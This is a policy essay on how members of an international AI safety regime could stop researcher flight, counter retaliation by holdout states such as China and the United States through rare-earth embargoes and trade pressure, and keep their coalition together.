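American law already works this way in other fields. In 2019 Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who lived in Singapore, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea. The United States arrested him when he came back to the country, and sentenced him in 2022 to more than five years in prison for helping North Korea evade sanctions. The case would deter a researcher who wanted to go home one day, but it would do less to stop one who planned to stay in the non-member state. It would do little to stop that state's own citizens from returning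 there after years in a member's laboratory.

Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to detect banned work inside member countries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests concentrating on "high-risk" people and organisations, such as those whose permitted work closely resembles what the treaty bans. Inspectors could then notice if several of these people resigned or moved abroad together. A list of whom to watch would also be useful to a foreign recruiter, so the inspectors would have to keep it secret.

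MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a non-member to hire. Western governments did something similar in the 1990s, when they funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and the evidence is encouraging. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, but scientists with Western grants were less willing.

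Those grants were cheap because Russian salaries had collapsed, but AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world. Supporting 10,000 of them at $1 million each would cost a regime $10 billion a year, though many would probably accept less to stay near their families. Some would also refuse on principle to leave, especially if they agreed that the banned work was dangerous.

Nobody has shown that AI regulation has driven many researchers away. According to Stanford HAI's figures, France and Germany gained about as many researchers as they lost in 2025, the year after the EU's AI Act became law. The inflow to the United States collapsed even though it has few AI rules. These figures are weak evidence about a stricter regime, because the Act mostly doesn't apply to research until a company puts a model on the market. They do suggest that pay, visas and access to chips matter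 more to most researchers than safety paperwork does.

Limits on research itself could have a larger effect. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. At least one leading scientist, Roger Pedersen, moved from California to Cambridge. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, estimated that American output in the field fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years. American research then recovered, partly through work with foreign partners, which the policy still allowed.

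The policy limited only federal money, so most researchers could continue their work without emigrating. A regime that required tests before release would also let most AI researchers continue, and few would have reason to leave. MIRI's halt would stop the work itself while it lasted. It would need the duties and payments from its first day, and probably the chip controls too, because a researcher who moved to a country with no large data centres could do little there.

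### When AI does more of the research

All of these measures assume that advanced AI needs many skilled people, which is becoming less true. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

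The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of assignments to write the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says people remain central to its research (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Someone also has to choose the assignments and judge the results. A laboratory that lost 46% of its researchers therefore couldn't carry on as before.

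But the agents' improvement weakens any plan that depends on drawing ordinary engineers away from a state that refuses to join. Emigration takes years to reduce a country's workforce by much, whereas the agents' success rate on the shorter assignments doubled in seven months. A state with enough chips could use agents to do much of the work of the engineers it lost.

The agents need a lot of computing power, however. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth a day, which would come to about $5.75 million over 250 working days. A holdout that was short of chips couldn't support many such researchers. As AI does more of the research, members will probably gain less from controlling visas and more from controlling chips and access to the best agents.

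The few people who direct the agents may become more valuable for a while, since each can get much more done. That makes the flight of researchers more dangerous, because a country that could never have built a large laboratory might need only a small team, a big data centre and a good open-weight model. The use of agents also makes inspection harder. Inspectors would learn little from interviewing a researcher about experiments that agents had designed and run themselves, so they would need the agents' records, kept where the laboratory couldn't alter them.

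## How can states outside the regime resist or retaliate?

Nordhaus's climate club looked cheap partly because he assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate. A large holdout from an AI regime surely would. It could withhold something the members need, threaten them one at a time, form its own club, or wait for the members' exporters to complain. China and the United States have tried several of these methods since 2025, mostly in disputes over tariffs, chips and technology taxes.

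### China's counter-embargo

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in small amounts in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. When President Trump sharply raised tariffs in April 2025, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Ford ran short of magnets and stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. The United States seemed unprepared for the disruption, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*.

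In May the two governments agreed to lower tariffs and ease the licensing. Days later, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world broke American export rules, and Beijing complained that this undermined the truce. Washington then restricted sales to China of chip-design software and ethane, a gas used to make plastics. Just Security points out that ethane has little military use, so the aim was clearly to gain bargaining power. In June the United States dropped these new controls and China promised more regular mineral exports.

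The second round was more serious. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones (the affiliates rule). On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, on foreign goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would individually review licence applications involving advanced chips or AI with military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a freeze. The table follows the American account in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

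| What China agreed to do | What the United States agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Suspend the October controls | Suspend the affiliates rule for a year |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points |
| Suspend its retaliatory tariffs | Keep higher tariffs suspended until November 2026 |
| End its investigations of American chip companies | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year |
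| Buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 | |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need individual licences for the original seven metals. The White House was therefore too optimistic when it said the general licences amounted to removing the controls that China had imposed since 2023. Rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the dispute, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

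China has since renewed its concessions for short periods. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A separate suspension covering gallium, germanium and other minerals runs until 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step, so it would still have something to withhold if Washington became tougher.

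The counter-embargo stopped one new American restriction and may have delayed others. Just Security cites reports that Washington froze new export controls in the summer of 2025 to protect the trade talks. But the threat didn't make the United States lift its ban on the most advanced chips, and it didn't prevent the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China promised to retaliate against such curbs, but the rare-earth truce was still in place at the start of December.

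Members of an AI regime could prepare for a counter-embargo, though slowly. China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by financing an Australian producer, Lynas, and finding ways to use less. Over the next decade China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the American defence department agreed to buy a stake in the miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Members would need large stocks of rare earths, and probably refineries too, before they threatened China over AI. Otherwise their factories could run short of rare-earth magnets long before a shortage of chips changed Chinese policy.

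Few other holdouts control anything so hard to replace. The exception is the United States, which could withhold chips, cloud computing and its best models from any group that tried to penalise it.

### Pressure on members, one at a time

Most countries likely to found a regime without the United States sell a lot to American buyers, and many rely on American defence. American threats over foreign digital taxes and competition laws therefore suggest how the US government might respond if those countries tried to regulate American AI developers against its wishes.

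| Government | What Washington opposed | How the government responded |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A digital services tax | Cancelled it in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks |
| India | A tax on online advertising | Scrapped it in April 2025 |
| New Zealand | A planned digital services tax | Dropped the plan in May 2025 |
| South Korea | Platform rules and network fees | Promised in November 2025 not to discriminate against American companies |
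| Britain | A digital services tax | Kept it in its May 2025 trade deal |
| European Union | Competition rules and fines for technology companies | Continued to enforce them |

Governments that depended more on the American market generally gave way sooner. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, while the EU sent about a fifth. But India and New Zealand gave way even though India also sold only about a fifth of its exports there, and New Zealand less. Both may have thought a small tax wasn't worth a fight.

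The pressure continued after governments gave way. Trump broke off talks with Canada again in October 2025, this time over a television advertisement. Only five months after South Korea made its promise, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that he wanted "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU, and that he had drafted possible measures, according to The Korea Times (2026). A government that expects new demands after each concession has less reason to make the first one, as in Drezner's account of sanctions between rivals.

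The EU has been the hardest to move. In December 2025 Washington threatened fees or restrictions on European companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). In June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with Trump, he threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxed American technology companies' digital services (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). A month later he announced an investigation of the EU's fines on American companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). ITIF (2026), which supported the pressure, complained that Europe's general approach hadn't changed. In October the United States was still refusing to lower steel tariffs unless Brussels softened its competition rules, according to a Politico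 report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

By late November, EU leaders were discussing a new digital levy on large companies. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), summarising another Politico report, says many governments had become less afraid of a clash with Washington, partly because much of what they feared had already happened. Trump's party had also just lost the midterm elections. Germany was open to the levy, but the Netherlands was undecided and Ireland and Malta opposed it. Washington could try to exploit similar divisions over AI rules.

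It is harder to say whether American pressure has changed European AI law. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, which the American government had criticised. But European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards weren't ready. The EU didn't postpone its rules on general-purpose models.

Trade pressure can pull a state out of a regime as well as into one. The hypothetical state from the joining rule, which exports $300 billion a year, came out $9 billion ahead by joining when members bought 70% of its exports and it had $15 billion of AI gains to lose. Now suppose the United States is outside the regime, buys another 20% of the state's exports, worth $60 billion, and threatens to penalise it for joining. The state does better to stay out if the American penalty would cost it more than 15% of that trade, or $9 billion.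 Members buy more than three times as much from the state, but their penalty costs it only 10% of the trade, so a moderately harsher American penalty is enough to offset their larger share.

The middle-power agreement is especially exposed to this because its founders would probably include American allies such as Canada and Japan. Its proposers concede that Washington could press members one by one and make early defection attractive, and that their first version didn't address this. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, which could keep members in but would also make cautious governments more reluctant to sign. They rely more on convincing leaders that a superintelligence controlled by one superpower would end their countries' independence. A government that believed this would be hard to bribe, though its voters might still replace it after a bad enough recession.

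Members could also agree to retaliate together. If the United States put a tariff on Canadian cars, every member would put one on American goods. The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since 2023, lets it retaliate when a foreign government uses trade to force a change in the policy of the EU or a member state. An AI regime would need an equivalent for all its members, with the responses agreed in advance, because a single tariff threat can split a coalition before its governments have time to meet.

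American law now gives states outside the regime a little more time to respond to tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for many tariffs doesn't authorise them. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows tariffs after an investigation of a country's unfair practices. In one case described by EY (2026), officials allowed about a month for written comments and scheduled hearings for May, nearly two months after the case began.

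Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers seeking access to American AI could make a stronger threat, which is to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States shuts them out. This might sway the United States, but it is poorly suited to a safety regime. If members carried out the threat, they would speed up one of the two leading AI programmes and find it difficult to demand restraint from China.

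### A rival organisation

A large holdout can also offer other states an alternative to the regime. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

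WAICO's stated aims would suit a safety regime. Its agreement says AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. But the article mentions no tests, inspections or penalties, so for now WAICO looks more like a forum for development and diplomacy. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and China offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

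China can add free models to this offer, since its leading companies publish their weights. They also sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China would find it harder to provide large amounts of computing power, because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. A poor country could get a good model for its schools from China, but a country that wants to build a huge data centre still has to deal with the United States.

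Exclusive groups make China's offer more attractive. After ten Pax Silica partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry said that governments shouldn't draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that participation in AI governance shouldn't be a privilege granted by a few countries. This argument is self-serving, since China's government restricts exports and stops its own AI researchers from travelling, but it will still appeal to governments that Washington has left out. The November 2026 chip rule covers Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO, and a Chinese diplomat could easily describe it as a punishment.

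States excluded from the regime could form a rival group with a weaker standard. For example, the regime might require independent tests before a developer releases a model, while the rival group accepts the developer's own report. A company could then choose the easier certificate and sell to the rival group. Each state that joined this group would enlarge the market for models without independent tests, so other states would lose less by staying out of the regime.

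Governments don't seem to be splitting into separate blocs so far. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO in July and signed the appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models in September. The Science and Technology Daily cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that many middle powers are joining everything instead of choosing sides. They can do this freely while no group imposes penalties. A regime that made members cut AI trade with outsiders would force these countries to choose, and some would choose China.

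The regime could reduce this risk by judging conduct instead of membership. If WAICO ever adopted tests as strict as the regime's, the regime's members could accept WAICO's certificates. American and Chinese engineers already draft AI standards together in a joint committee of two international standards bodies, so they might agree on how to measure a dangerous ability before their governments agree on what to do about it. Franklin (2026) suggests the rift between Europe and the United States gives middle powers more room for such work with China, because Beijing has less reason to see them as American agents. Franklin also hopes a future American government would find it easier to join rules that most other powers had already accepted. That seems possible but could take years.

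### Splitting the coalition

A holdout may not need to retaliate if the members quarrel over who is losing business. The United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Argentina sold the Soviet Union much of the grain it needed. American farmers lost a customer, and President Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981. The next year he tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments resented giving up their contracts while American farmers were selling grain to the Soviets again. They told their companies to supply the equipment anyway, and Reagan dropped the restrictions in November 1982.

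American chip policy has caused similar resentment. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, while Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue. Just Security reports that allies already suspected the United States of using security as a pretext for commercial competition, and expects them to be even more reluctant to adopt controls that Washington might later trade away.

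The losses also fall unevenly. China bought about 36% of what ASML sold in 2024, roughly €10 billion worth. A total ban on sales to China would therefore hurt the Netherlands far more than a country with no chip industry, though both would share the safety benefit.

The political scientist Lisa Martin studied 99 sanctions cases in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that other states cooperated more when the country leading the sanctions accepted large costs itself and when an international institution supported them. If the United States led an AI regime, giving up Nvidia's sales to China would do more to keep allies in line than warning them about the danger.

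Members can also compensate those who lose most. When the UN banned trade with Iraq in 1990, Turkey closed a valuable oil pipeline. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gave Turkey oil and money, and creditor governments later forgave about half the debt owed to them by Egypt, another important coalition member. The coalition held, although Iraq left Kuwait only after a war.

Lithuania received more modest help. In 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", and China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed foreign companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Taiwan set up an investment fund, and the EU approved a €130 million aid scheme for the companies affected. The office kept its name. But China had been buying only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so this was an easy test.

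Automatic penalties can stop one government from blocking a decision to punish, but they can't make that government enforce the penalty. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran in 2025. They refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

EU sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all member states renew them, which has given Hungary regular chances to demand exemptions. In December 2025 the EU used a different legal power to keep Russian central bank assets frozen indefinitely, so that no single government could release them by blocking a renewal. Members of an AI regime should do the same with chip controls, requiring a vote to lift a restriction rather than to continue it.

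None of these cases proves that compensation or automatic penalties will hold an AI coalition together, since their members had other reasons to stay. They do suggest that the costs are manageable. ASML's revenue from China is about €10 billion a year, and compensating the company would take less than that, because it could sell some of the machines to other customers and would save the cost of building the rest.

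### Does mutual dependence make a bargain easier?

So far, dependence has looked like a weakness for a sender, but the opposing view is that two states that can badly hurt each other have good reason to negotiate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, makes a version of this case. It borrows three conditions for economic pressure to work from the scholar William Norris: the sender must need the trade less than the target does, the target must lack substitutes, and the demand must be small enough to accept. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of them, because China could retaliate, companies rerouted their trade through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, and Beijing would not accept permanent technological inferiority.

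The essay argues that AI safety might be easier because both countries are exposed to the same accidents and only about two dozen laboratories matter. It recommends starting with a channel for reporting incidents and common tests for dangerous abilities. This is plausible for accidents that both governments fear, but it doesn't show who would accept limits on a model expected to give a military advantage. The essay itself warns that open-weight models are making the group of relevant actors harder to control.

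The record since 2025 partly supports the optimists. Each serious escalation between the United States and China ended in a truce within weeks or a few months. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their first two meetings produced a trade board, a plan for tariff cuts and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the AI agreement in September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they went further on AI in November, but AsiaOne's account of that meeting lists no such result.

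The talks have produced a channel for discussing AI, but no public commitment to test, slow or inspect a model. There is no evidence that trade pressure produced the channel, since both leaders may simply have become more worried about the technology. Mutual dependence has clearly stopped each government from carrying out its worst threats, and it would also stop them from carrying out threats meant to enforce a safety regime.

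Beijing holds back part of each concession in case Washington imposes new measures, which also creates a risk for any future deal. If it treated AI inspections the same way, it could suspend them over a tariff on electric cars or an arms sale to Taiwan. The two governments could reduce this risk by listing in advance which chip controls would ease as inspections proceeded, and by keeping those controls out of their other trade disputes. Just Security similarly recommends that American policy in general separate controls that protect security from those Washington is willing to trade. China would have to make the same distinction for its rare earth controls.
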